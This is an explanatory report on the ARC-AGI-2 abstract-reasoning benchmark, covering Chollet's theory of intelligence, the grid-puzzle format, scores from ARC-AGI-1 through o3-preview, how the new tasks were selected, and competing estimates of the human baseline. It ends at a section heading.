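# ARC-AGI-2: how the test of abstract reasoning works and what its scores show about general intelligence

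## 2019 to 2024: a definition of intelligence and the first ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, made up of puzzles on coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver works out an unstated rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests and runs competitions on them, released the benchmark in March 2025. That spring, the best systems solved about 3% of its hidden puzzles. The top score in the December 2026 competition results was 91.25%. The Foundation designed the benchmark to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen, which it regards as central to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. Researchers disagree about whether the rising scores reflect this ability.

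François Chollet (2019), then an AI researcher at Google and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, presented the puzzle format and the theory behind it in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper introduced a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the Foundation now calls ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the same format and principles.

### How a puzzle works

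Each puzzle, called a task, contains several demonstration pairs, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more test inputs for which the solver must produce the output. A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see the values as colours, and programs receive them as lists of digits. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report a median of three demonstration pairs per task.

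ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a task small enough to describe in full. Every grid is two cells by two. The guide doesn't specify the colours, so this report calls them blue, yellow, pink and green on a black background.

- In the first demonstration pair, the input has a blue cell at the top left and three black cells. The output is entirely blue.
- In the second, a yellow cell sits at the bottom left, and the output is entirely yellow.
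- In the third, a pink cell sits at the bottom left, and the output is entirely pink.
- The test input has a green cell at the bottom right.

The rule is that the one coloured cell fills the whole grid, so the answer is four green cells.

A solver can get even a task this small wrong. In all three demonstrations the coloured cell is in the left-hand column, so the rule "fill the grid with the colour in the left-hand column" also fits. On the test input the coloured cell is on the right, and a solver following that rule would have nothing to copy. People settle on the simpler rule without noticing that they had a choice. The test colour, green, never appears in the demonstrations, so a solver also cannot find the answer by reusing a colour from them. In larger tasks, many more rules could fit the demonstrations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes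 a task in which red line segments act as mirrors, and the solver has to draw light-blue diamond shapes symmetrically around them after seeing only two demonstrations.

The solver chooses the dimensions of the output grid and the colour of every cell. Scoring is all or nothing, so an answer with one wrong cell out of 900 scores zero. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts at each test input; the current rules allow two.

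### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet wrote the 2019 paper partly to criticize how AI researchers measured progress. They compared machines with people at particular activities, such as board games and video games, and took a high score as a sign of intelligence. Chollet objected that a high score can come from the developers' own knowledge or from large amounts of training data. A programmer who understands chess can write that understanding into a program, and a company with enough recorded games can train a system until it has seen something close to almost every position that matters. Either system may play very well without having shown that it could learn a different game.

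The quantity Chollet wanted to measure instead is skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The full formula in the paper uses algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In simplified form it reads:

> intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

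"Task" here means any activity a system might learn, such as driving or playing chess, so the term covers more than ARC puzzles.

- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system still has to supply for itself. Take the shortest program that performs the task to the required level, then ask how much of it someone could reconstruct from the best solution to the training examples and from what the system contained at the start. If all of it, the difficulty is zero. If almost none of it, the difficulty is close to one.
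- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution already present in the system before it begins to learn, whether evolution or a programmer put it there.
- Experience is the useful information that the system takes from its training. Data that repeat what it already has, or that have no bearing on the task, add nothing.

To see how the formula works, suppose that two systems reach full skill, 1.0, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and that both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs experience worth 0.05 and the other needs 0.3. The first scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.05), or 2, and the second scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1, although an ordinary benchmark would rate them equally. If the generalisation difficulty were zero, because the training examples already contained the whole solution, both systems would score zero however well they performed.

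Chollet's formula averages over a chosen range of tasks, which for him is the human range, not all conceivable problems. The formula measures information and leaves out computation. Chollet mentions the efficient use of computing power, time and energy as separate matters that a fuller account could add. That omission became important in 2024, when a system reached a high score on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle.

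*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions the definition. It grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. One of its speakers had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. ARC is still useful on this broader view, but a perfect score would demonstrate only one part of intelligence, even if the test measured efficient learning flawlessly.

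### Why the tasks have to be new to the developers

Chollet argued for a stricter standard of novelty than the usual one, which considers only what a system has met in training. Under his standard, which he called developer-aware generalisation, the system has to handle situations that neither it nor its developers have encountered. Suppose a programmer studies a set of puzzles and writes a routine for each. The puzzles are new to the program in the narrow sense that it never trained on them, but the programmer did the reasoning, so the program's score reflects the programmer's intelligence.

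Some of the tasks therefore have to be kept secret. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page lists 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, and a private evaluation set of 100 tasks used to decide the competitions from 2020 to 2024. In mid-2024 the Foundation added a semi-private set of 100 tasks for testing commercial models. These models run on their owners' computers, so the Foundation has to send the tasks to them and can no longer be sure that nobody outside has a copy.

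Developers can prepare for the hidden tasks even if those tasks stay secret. A developer who has studied 800 public tasks knows a good deal about what the hidden ones will look like, and can build that knowledge into a system or train it on a large number of similar generated puzzles. Either approach would increase the denominator in Chollet's formula and so lower the result, but neither lowers an ARC score.

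An ARC score is the percentage of hidden test items that a solver gets right, which corresponds at most to the "skill" term in Chollet's formula. Chollet tried to hold the other terms steady by designing the test to assume little prior knowledge, give few examples and make every task different. He did not measure those terms, and he concedes in the 2019 paper that ARC does not quantify generalisation difficulty. Modern commercial models are trained on a large part of the internet, and outsiders do not know how much relevant knowledge such a model started with or how much relevant material it has seen. Two systems with the same ARC score could therefore differ greatly in intelligence as Chollet defined it.

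### Core Knowledge and fluid intelligence

A test that compares people with machines is unfair if its puzzles depend on things that only one side could have learned. A vocabulary test, for example, favours whoever has read more. Chollet therefore limited the knowledge needed for his puzzles and stated openly what it was. He took it from research on Core Knowledge, much of it by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Core Knowledge is a term from developmental psychology for basic concepts that people have from birth or acquire very early. Chollet and colleagues say that children typically acquire these concepts before the age of four.

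ARC draws on four groups of them. The first is objects. Touching cells of one colour usually form a single thing, which persists when it moves and can bump into other things. The second is goals, as when a line appears to head for a target and steer round an obstacle. The third is arithmetic with small numbers, such as counting shapes or finding the largest. The fourth is elementary geometry, which includes symmetry, rotation, and whether one shape contains another. The toy task above requires little more than seeing a coloured cell as a thing and the black around it as background. No task requires language or facts about the world. The public training tasks are partly meant to let a solver learn all the concepts that the hidden tasks use.

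Because ARC assumes so little knowledge, it is supposed to test fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on knowledge learned for them. Psychologists contrast this with crystallised intelligence, the use of skills and facts a person has already acquired, as when a doctor recognises a common rash. The usual tests of fluid intelligence are visual puzzles such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test from 1938 in which a person picks the missing piece of a pattern. Vahdati and colleagues say ARC was modelled partly on these puzzles. The main difference is that an ARC solver has to build the answer cell by cell, while a person taking Raven's test chooses from a list and will sometimes guess correctly.

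### Construct validity

Nobody can observe fluid intelligence directly, so an examiner has to infer it from a person's answers, and the inference may be wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalised the idea in the 1950s. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies it to AI, where the "construct" is the unobservable capability behind a benchmark score.

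*Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists the main kinds of evidence for a test's validity. Face validity means that the test looks right for its purpose. ARC does well here, since its puzzles resemble those that psychologists already use on people. Content validity means that the test covers the ability it is meant to measure. ARC is weaker here, because silent, static puzzles with one correct answer leave out much of what people do with their intelligence. Scores should also correlate with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

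*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined these correlations for 56 benchmarks. One benchmark, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias in a model's answers. But the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy matched their ranking on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their ranking on other bias tests, so BBQ accuracy may largely reflect reasoning. According to the same paper, few benchmarks, if any, have a record of validation in this sense. Even close agreement between a new benchmark and an older one does little to prove the new one valid, because the older one may itself be invalid.

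Chollet acknowledged in his 2019 paper that ARC's validity had not been established, and he proposed two ways to investigate it. The first was to give the test to large numbers of people and analyse the results as psychologists do. The second was to check whether systems with higher ARC scores were also more useful on other tasks, but this had to wait for systems that could solve the puzzles.

### Five years of scores on ARC-AGI-1

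The first ARC competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests, with $20,000 in prizes. The winning program solved 20% of the private evaluation set. It used program search, trying combinations of simple grid operations, such as rotating, mirroring or filling, until one combination turned every demonstration input into its output. Two more contests followed in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes.

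Over the same years, companies were building ever larger language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024. The best ARC score in early 2024 was still only about 34%, and it did not come from simply giving the puzzles to a chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Larger models had brought large gains on most other benchmarks of the period, and Chollet took the low ARC scores as evidence that size alone was adding knowledge but not much ability to deal with novelty.

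The 2024 ARC Prize offered $1.1 million and drew better results. A team called the ARChitects won with 53.5% on the private set. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but did not publish its code, which the rules required prizewinners to do. The leading teams' systems adapted to each task while solving it, for instance through test-time training, which updates a model's weights using the task's demonstration pairs.

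A larger jump came in December, weeks after the competition closed. OpenAI invited the Foundation to test o3-preview, an unreleased model that wrote long stretches of reasoning before answering. The Foundation ran it on the semi-private set at two levels of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the details, except the first of the two cost estimates, which comes from Chollet and colleagues.

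| | Lower computation | Higher computation |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Answers sampled per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens (word fragments) processed in all | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task, as estimated in *ARC-AGI-2* | $200 | $20,000 |
| Cost per task, as repriced in December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

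The two sets of costs differ because OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the Foundation had to estimate its price from those of other models. The lower figures assume $80 per million tokens, the rate for the later o3-pro. On either estimate, gaining the last twelve percentage points multiplied the cost by a hundred or more. The Foundation had paid people roughly $5 for each task they solved. After the o3-preview test, it began to require that every score be reported with its cost.

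OpenAI had not disclosed the design of o3-preview, so ARC Prize speculated about how it differed from GPT-4o. It suggested that an ordinary language model stores many small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves the closest match and the model runs it, which works well unless a problem has no close match. The new model seemed instead to search through many possible chains of reasoning, while another component judged which were promising, and to build a new program from existing parts. ARC Prize concluded that the model could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, and called the result a genuine breakthrough.

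OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, and the Foundation had no version without that training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the training had helped. Even with the larger computing budget, the model failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find easy. ARC Prize wrote in the same report that passing ARC-AGI did not mean achieving AGI, and that Chollet did not think o3 had achieved it.

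Whether o3-preview did better than people depended on which people it was compared with. Chollet and colleagues write that it passed the "nominal human baseline". Two people who had tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, well above o3-preview. In a New York University study that Vahdati and colleagues cite, the average paid online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks, well below o3-preview's higher score.

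The version of o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April 2025 scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, with less computing power for each answer and no direct training on ARC tasks. Because several things had changed at once, the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

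Commercial models soon caught up at a fraction of the price. By February 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.88 per task, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% at $7.17. Scores this high mean that the test is saturated and no longer separates strong systems. The Foundation had already described ARC-AGI-1 as saturating in its December 2024 report. Based on early trials, it predicted that o3 might score below 30% on a harder successor in the same format, even with a large budget.

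## March 2025: how the ARC-AGI-2 tasks were designed and selected

The harder successor had been in preparation for about three years when o3-preview appeared. Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. They kept the format but replaced the hidden tasks, because they had found five faults in ARC-AGI-1:

- Brute-force search could solve a large share of the hidden tasks.
- Contestants had received thousands of scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and each score gave away a little about those tasks.
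- The Foundation had no proper human baseline for the hidden tasks. Two people had tried them, and outside researchers had tested people only on the public ones, under varying conditions.
- Able people could solve more than 97% of the tasks without much effort, so the test could not measure the upper range of human ability.
- The public evaluation tasks had generally turned out easier than the private ones, so a score on one set was a poor guide to the other.

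The Foundation tested just over 400 people on candidate tasks to fill the gap in human data, and used their results to choose and sort the tasks.

### Brute-force program search

The program that won the 2020 competition searched through combinations of simple grid operations. This kind of brute-force search doesn't require any understanding of the task. It tries every possible sequence of operations, shortest first, until one reproduces all the demonstrations, and then applies that sequence to the test input.

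A later analysis found that all the entries from that year had together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly with variations of brute-force search, while the winner alone had solved 20%. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the test might reward computing power more than reasoning. The 49% is a generous estimate of what search could do at the time, since it combines the successes of many teams with different lists of operations, and some of those successes may have been luck. But a contestant could also have combined the programs and solved many of the same tasks.

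Search did well on ARC-AGI-1 because the rules were short. Most of its tasks need only one or two reasoning steps, according to Vahdati and colleagues. *ARC-AGI 2025* (2025), a review of research on the benchmark, mentions ARC-DSL, a programming language for ARC puzzles with about 160 basic operations. If a rule is a sequence of *n* operations, and each can be any of the 160, there are 160ⁿ sequences to try. A computer testing a million sequences a second would try every sequence of two operations in about 0.03 seconds, but would need about 29 hours to try every sequence of five.

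| Operations in the rule | Sequences of that length | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 25,600 | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 4.1 million | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 655 million | 11 minutes |
| 5 | 105 billion | 29 hours |
| 6 | 16.8 trillion | 194 days |

Each extra operation multiplies the work by 160, so a computer 160 times as fast can only search sequences one step longer in the same time. The 2025 competition gave each entry 12 hours for 240 tasks, or three minutes per task. At the assumed speed, that is enough to try every three-step sequence and about a quarter of the four-step ones. Growth is also exponential in real searches, but it is faster when operations need settings, such as which colour to change. A well-written program slows the growth by skipping sequences that lead to the same grid.

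A solver can avoid trying every sequence by ruling out unlikely operations. If it could tell at each step that only five of the 160 operations were plausible, a six-step rule would leave 15,625 sequences, which the same computer would finish in a fraction of a second. People seem to narrow their choices in this way. Longer rules should therefore favour solvers that have some grasp of the task, which is why the designers wanted them.

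The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in, however. A programmer who adds an operation for "recolour each shape according to its number of holes" turns a rule of five or six steps into a rule of one, but the solver then has a longer list of operations to search. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) report from their own work on a search-based solver for ARC-AGI-2 that the language has to be rich enough to express the answer, but that the search grows rapidly with every symbol added to it. Long rules therefore give little protection if programmers can guess which combinations will come up, so the hidden rules also have to be new.

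### Ten thousand scores on the same hundred tasks

The private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 stayed the same through four competitions between 2020 and 2024. Contestants never saw the tasks, but they did see their scores, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that they received about 10,000 of them over those years. A team learns very little from one score, but if it changes one part of its program and the score rises, it has learned something about the hidden tasks, and it can do this repeatedly.

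A team can overfit to the hidden tasks without trying to work out what they are. Suppose its method can solve 30% of tasks of this kind, and it submits 100 versions that differ only by chance in which tasks they get right. The scores will scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, and the best will typically be about 41%. If the team keeps that version, it will appear to have made progress, but the same version would score about 30% on 100 new tasks. Real versions of a program mostly solve the same tasks, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still raise scores.

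Chollet and colleagues call this a substantial risk but do not estimate how much it had raised scores. For the 2025 competition, the Foundation used new hidden sets and showed contestants only their semi-private scores during the contest. It calculated the private scores once, after the contest ended.

### Four kinds of difficulty

People could often solve an ARC-AGI-1 task almost at a glance, but in the Foundation's tests they took an average of 2.7 minutes to complete an ARC-AGI-2 task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on its next benchmark, gives average times of about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. The 300-second average is nearly double the earlier 2.7-minute one, but both suggest that ARC-AGI-2 tasks take people much longer than ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

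Part of the increase comes from size. The new tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts, so even the shortest complete description of one contains more information. A larger grid also gives a solver more cells to get wrong, even when the rule is simple. But the designers mainly wanted to test compositional generalisation, which means combining familiar rules or concepts in new ways. Chollet and colleagues describe four forms of it and give an example of each, identified by its eight-character code in the dataset.

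Task 898e7135 combines several rules that affect one another. The solver has to crop the grid to a rectangular frame containing holes of various shapes, resize each coloured object, and place it in the hole with the same shape. An object's correct size depends on its hole, so the solver has to match the two before resizing the object. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks, by contrast, have one rule for the whole grid, such as "objects fall down".

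In task cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the previous one went. One misplaced object makes the whole answer wrong, so a solver that places each object correctly 90% of the time would solve a ten-object task only 35% of the time. Such tasks suit systems that can work in stages. *ARC-AGI 2025* points out that repeating an operation on a partly finished grid allows computations that may be impossible in a single pass through a neural network.

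The rule in task b5ca7ac4 changes with context. The solver must separate the shapes in the grid and stack them at one side, which depends on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. A programmer would write this as an "if" statement. A solver that notices only the stacking will fail. A program that searches only through plain sequences of operations cannot express the condition unless its author has built one into an operation.

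Finally, some tasks contain symbols, which are objects that stand for something other than themselves, and the solver has to learn what they mean from the task. Chollet and colleagues use task e3721c99, described below, as their example.

These categories overlap. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) listed three kinds of difficulty instead of four, and it used task cbebaa4b to illustrate rules that apply together. The designers have not published how many tasks belong to each kind, so nobody can break down a system's score on the hidden sets by category.

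### One task from input to output

The grids in task e3721c99 contain a legend made of coloured blocks with holes, as well as grey shapes, some of which also have holes. In Favole and colleagues' summary of the rule, each grey shape takes the colour that the legend pairs with its number of holes, or vanishes. Ray (2026), in *Building an ARC-2 Solver*, divides the work into finding each grey object, counting its holes, looking up the colour and applying it.

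In a short, invented example, the legend has a blue block with one hole, a red block with two and a green block with three. The solver would treat four grey shapes as follows.

| Grey shape in the input | Holes | Legend block with as many holes | Result in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | Blue | Blue ring |
| Figure of eight | 2 | Red | Red figure of eight |
| Ladder with three gaps | 3 | Green | Green ladder |
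| Ladder with four gaps | 4 | None | Empty background |

The shapes need not resemble the blocks in any other way, so a solver has to treat the blocks as instructions. Looking for matching outlines, or for a symmetry between the legend and the rest of the grid, will not help.

A hole is a patch of background that the shape completely encloses. To count the holes, a program can start at the edge of the grid and mark every background cell it can reach. Each connected group of unmarked background cells is one hole. The programmer has to decide whether cells that touch only at a corner are connected, because the choice can change the number of holes and even the number of objects. Favole and colleagues show a small grid in which two green objects become one if corner contact counts as a connection.

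One of the test inputs in this task is 30 by 30, so the solver has to get 900 cells right. Ray tested whether language models could do this when they already knew the rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on this task. When it received the grids as text, it failed on almost every grey object and succeeded only on a few shapes without holes. It did better when Ray supplied both text and an enlarged image with gridlines and asked it to describe its plan first. Its answer was then 92.4% similar to the correct grid, but would still score zero under ARC's rules. The descriptions showed that the model had merged separate shapes and miscounted holes.

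This was one person's experiment on one task, but it complicates the designers' explanation that AI systems failed on e3721c99 because they did not treat the blocks as having a meaning. A system could interpret the legend correctly and still fail because it cannot reliably detect how many holes a shape has.

### From candidate tasks to finished sets

The designers tested 1,417 tasks on people for evaluation sets that would hold 360. They started with more tasks than they needed because showing extra ones to people already being paid for a session cost little. Foundation staff and partners wrote most of the new tasks, and members of Ndea, an AI company that Chollet and his co-author Mike Knoop had founded, contributed some. The designers also added unused tasks from earlier versions of ARC.

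The Foundation kept a candidate task if at least two people had each solved at least one of its test inputs within two attempts. It set aside the tasks that were too hard for people and suggested that they might one day form a more extreme benchmark. To counter brute force, it removed from the evaluation sets every task that any entry in the 2020 contest had solved. Some unsolved tasks from ARC-AGI-1 carried over, and ARC Prize used them before the launch to estimate how o3-preview would score on the new benchmark.

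Icecuber, the winning program from 2020, later scored 17% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on those of ARC-AGI-2, which is about two tasks out of 120. The drop partly reflects how the tasks were selected. The designers had deliberately removed the old tasks that Icecuber could solve, so it was bound to do badly on any that remained. Only its failures on the newly written tasks suggest that the new designs are hard to solve by search. The ARChitects' 2024 entry, which used test-time training, gives better evidence because it wasn't used to filter the tasks. Its score fell from 56% to 2.5%.

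Reviewers also looked for duplicates by comparing the surviving tasks side by side and flagging any two that a single program would probably solve. A group then discussed each flagged pair and changed the selection until no overlaps remained. *Data Understanding*, a contestant's notes on the dataset, adds that the designers removed tasks that overlapped with the training tasks. These checks depended on people's judgement of what one program could do, and two tasks can pass them while still sharing an idea.

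In the final checks, two outside testers completed every evaluation task, and a reviewer other than the author examined additional tasks. The checks revealed a few demonstration pairs with wrongly coloured cells, which the designers corrected. People had ignored these cells and still found the right answers, but a program that had to reproduce every demonstration exactly would have rejected the correct rule.

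They then sorted the tasks into three evaluation sets of equal difficulty. They calculated the share of people who had completely solved each task and distributed the tasks so that the average share differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. They preferred to put new tasks in the hidden sets, and they kept tasks that were already public in public use. ARC Prize describes the result as follows:

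| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Matched for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Everyone | No |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Yes |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | The Foundation, and companies whose models it tests | Yes |
| Private evaluation | 120 | A few trusted people | Yes |

The matching was meant to prevent the public set from being easier than the private one, as it had been before. On the benchmark's web page, Chollet and colleagues say that they also used results from AI systems, and that a system's scores on the three sets should differ by less than one point unless it has overfitted. That can be true only on average. Even if the three sets were random draws from the same pool, a system able to solve half the tasks in the pool could easily score 47% on one set and 53% on another, because each set has only 120 tasks. A gap of a few points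 between a public and a private score therefore does not prove overfitting.

Sets with equal averages can also differ in other ways. A set in which people solve every task 60% of the time has the same average as one in which they solve half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, but a system that can do only easy tasks would score better on the second. Because the public set contains more old tasks, an AI model is also more likely to have been exposed to its contents on the internet.

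ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 training tasks. The launch announcement gives this number, as does the dataset's documentation, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, which describes the tasks as a mixture of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and new ones. People who have worked with the files also report 1,000, including in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models for the competition. *ARC Prize 2025*, the report by Chollet and colleagues on that year's competition, gives 400, all imported from ARC-AGI-1. That is the size of ARC-AGI-1's training set, and the report probably carried it over by mistake.

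According to *Data Understanding*, the 1,000 training tasks include almost all the ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Since only 800 of those were public, at least 200 must have come from elsewhere. The designers also put tasks that most people had found easy into the training set, and they did not test the whole set on people. A system can therefore do very well on the training tasks and still fail almost everything in the evaluation sets.

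### Tasks aimed at the weaknesses of AI

The designers chose their four kinds of difficulty partly because AI reasoning systems had trouble with them. ARC Prize studied where those systems went wrong, and it lists new tasks designed to challenge them among the changes from ARC-AGI-1. On task e3721c99, the systems checked for symmetry, tried mirroring the grid and even noticed which elements were connected, but did not treat the symbols as having a meaning. They could consistently find and apply a rule if a task had only one or very few, but struggled when several rules interacted. When a rule depended on context, they tended to focus on superficial patterns and miss what determined how the rule applied. At launch, no leading reasoning system had solved any of the three tasks that ARC Prize used as illustrations.

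This approach of targeting the failures of current systems follows from the Foundation's view of AGI. The Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and it would regard AGI as achieved when nobody can find any more of them.

Designers can make a benchmark hard for AI models in a stronger or a weaker way. In the stronger version, they run a particular model on every candidate task and keep only the tasks it fails, which guarantees that model a score near zero. In the weaker version, they write new tasks of a kind that such models find hard. ARC-AGI-2's designers did something like the stronger version with the programs from 2020, but they report only the weaker one for the models of 2024 and 2025. *Data Understanding* likewise argues that the designers could have made o3 score zero but chose not to, and that scores dropped because the tasks were more complex. Work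 on the benchmark also began about three years before o3-preview, which limits how much the study of reasoning models can have shaped it.

The designers discarded tasks that people could not solve and wrote others with the failures of existing AI systems in mind. Both choices widened the gap between human and machine scores. The low scores of spring 2025 showed that the systems of the time had real weaknesses, but not how common those weaknesses were across reasoning problems in general.

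## November 2024 to May 2025: the human tests and the disputed human baseline

The Foundation's tests on people guided the choice of tasks and produced the human scores that readers compare with those of AI systems. Published figures for these scores include 100%, 75%, 66%, 62%, 60% and about 53%.

### The study

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in 515 sittings of 90 minutes between November 2024 and May 2025, most of them at one venue in San Diego. Up to 34 people worked in the room at once, each alone at a computer. They filled in a short survey, completed a tutorial and then received candidate tasks in random order. The Foundation paid them $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved.

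The testers made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 8,277 of those attempts (62%) succeeded. Looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes, and the median successful one took 2.2. Testers averaged 26 attempts and 16 successes per sitting. ARC Prize put the cost at $17 per task, mostly because of the attendance fees, and estimated that people could do the work for $2 to $5.

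Testers differed considerably in speed and accuracy, and the faster ones tended to be more accurate. The researchers found no clear, statistically significant link between performance and occupation, programming skill, mathematical training or self-reported talent for puzzles. They concluded that the tasks measure general problem-solving and not specialised knowledge. The result suggests that specialists have no great advantage, but it is weak evidence about what the tasks measure, partly because people may judge their own talent for puzzles badly. A correlation with an established test of fluid intelligence, such as Raven's matrices, would be stronger evidence, but the researchers report none.

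### What each figure averages over

The Foundation scores an AI system by taking the fraction of test inputs the system got right in each task, then averaging those fractions over the 120 tasks. A human figure is comparable only if it covers the semi-private set, or a set matched to it, and is averaged in roughly the same way.

| Figure | What it covers | Comparable with an AI score on the semi-private set? |
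|---|---|---|
| 100% | Share of evaluation tasks that at least two testers solved | No, it pools many people |
| 75% | Tasks in the finished benchmark, apparently including easy training tasks | No |
| 66% | Average on the public evaluation set, according to the dataset's documentation | Roughly |
| 62% | All attempts, including those at discarded candidates | No |
| 60% | Average on the semi-private set, as published at launch | Yes, the closest match |
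| About 53% | A forum author's estimate for the semi-private set | In principle, but probably too low |

The 60% figure dates from March 2025, two months before testing ended, which may be why it differs from the 66%. The Foundation has also described the 66% in more than one way. In the May 2025 version of their report, Chollet and colleagues called it the share of attempted tasks that the average tester solved. In the January 2026 version, it is the share of all attempted test inputs that testers solved. These two measures can differ widely. If one person solves 9 tasks out of 10 and another solves 10 out of 40, their average score is 57.5%, but together they solved 38% of the tasks they attempted.

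The lowest estimate comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It uses a reading of the Foundation's chart that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. The Foundation had said that about nine or ten people attempted each task, and 4.8 divided by nine is 53%. An earlier version, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, used a reading of 4.3 for the private set and arrived at about 48%.

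The divisor is probably too large. The 13,405 attempts average 7.25 for each of the 1,848 test inputs and 9.5 for each of the 1,417 candidate tasks, so the Foundation's "about 9-10 participants" may count a person twice for trying two test inputs in the same task. The chart appears to count the people who solved each test input, which makes 7.25 the better divisor. Using it changes the author's two readings to 66% and 59%, close to the Foundation's 66% and 60%.

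The same calculation explains the 75%. The forum author estimated from the chart that it included about 350 training tasks, with an average of about 6.4 solvers, which gives a success rate of 88%. Combining those with 360 evaluation tasks at 59% to 66% gives an overall average of 74% to 77%. These figures rely on approximate chart readings and assume that each set had the same number of testers per input. Readers can check them against the individual results that ARC Prize has published. On present evidence, the average tester would have scored about 60% to 66% on the semi-private set.

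### Comparison with ARC-AGI-1

At launch, ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-2 as keeping "the same relative ease for humans" as its predecessor. It listed the average person at 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2. The first figure matches a result in *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,729 paid online workers. Most received five tasks drawn at random from either the public training set or the public evaluation set. They had three attempts at each task and learned after every attempt whether it was correct.

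| Attempts allowed | Training tasks solved | Evaluation tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 76.2% | 64.2% |

ARC Prize stated that every score in its launch table allowed two attempts, but the 64.2% figure allowed three. With two attempts, the result is 60.2%, almost the same as the average on ARC-AGI-2. The 60.2% figure is uncertain because 242 of the 946 people given evaluation tasks left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would fall to 52.4% if those people had failed all their remaining tasks and rise to 65.4% if they had solved them all.

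The newer tasks were probably harder, as the designers intended, since people with more reason to try got only the same average score on them. Those people earned $5 for every solved task, while the online workers who attempted the older tasks received $10 for the whole experiment and at most a $1 bonus.

The times don't give a clear ranking either. The online workers spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, much longer than the median attempt in San Diego. Even when LeGris and colleagues counted only long pauses between clicks, as a rough measure of thinking, successful workers averaged 1 minute 37 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the 30 seconds per ARC-AGI-1 task that *ARC-AGI-3* gives.

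The H-ARC results also cast doubt on the 77% that Vahdati and colleagues reported for online workers on the public evaluation tasks. That figure is close to H-ARC's result for the training tasks and probably refers to those instead. Online workers averaged 60% to 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Both of o3-preview's December 2024 scores were higher, but the model took a different set of tasks.

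### The 100% human panel

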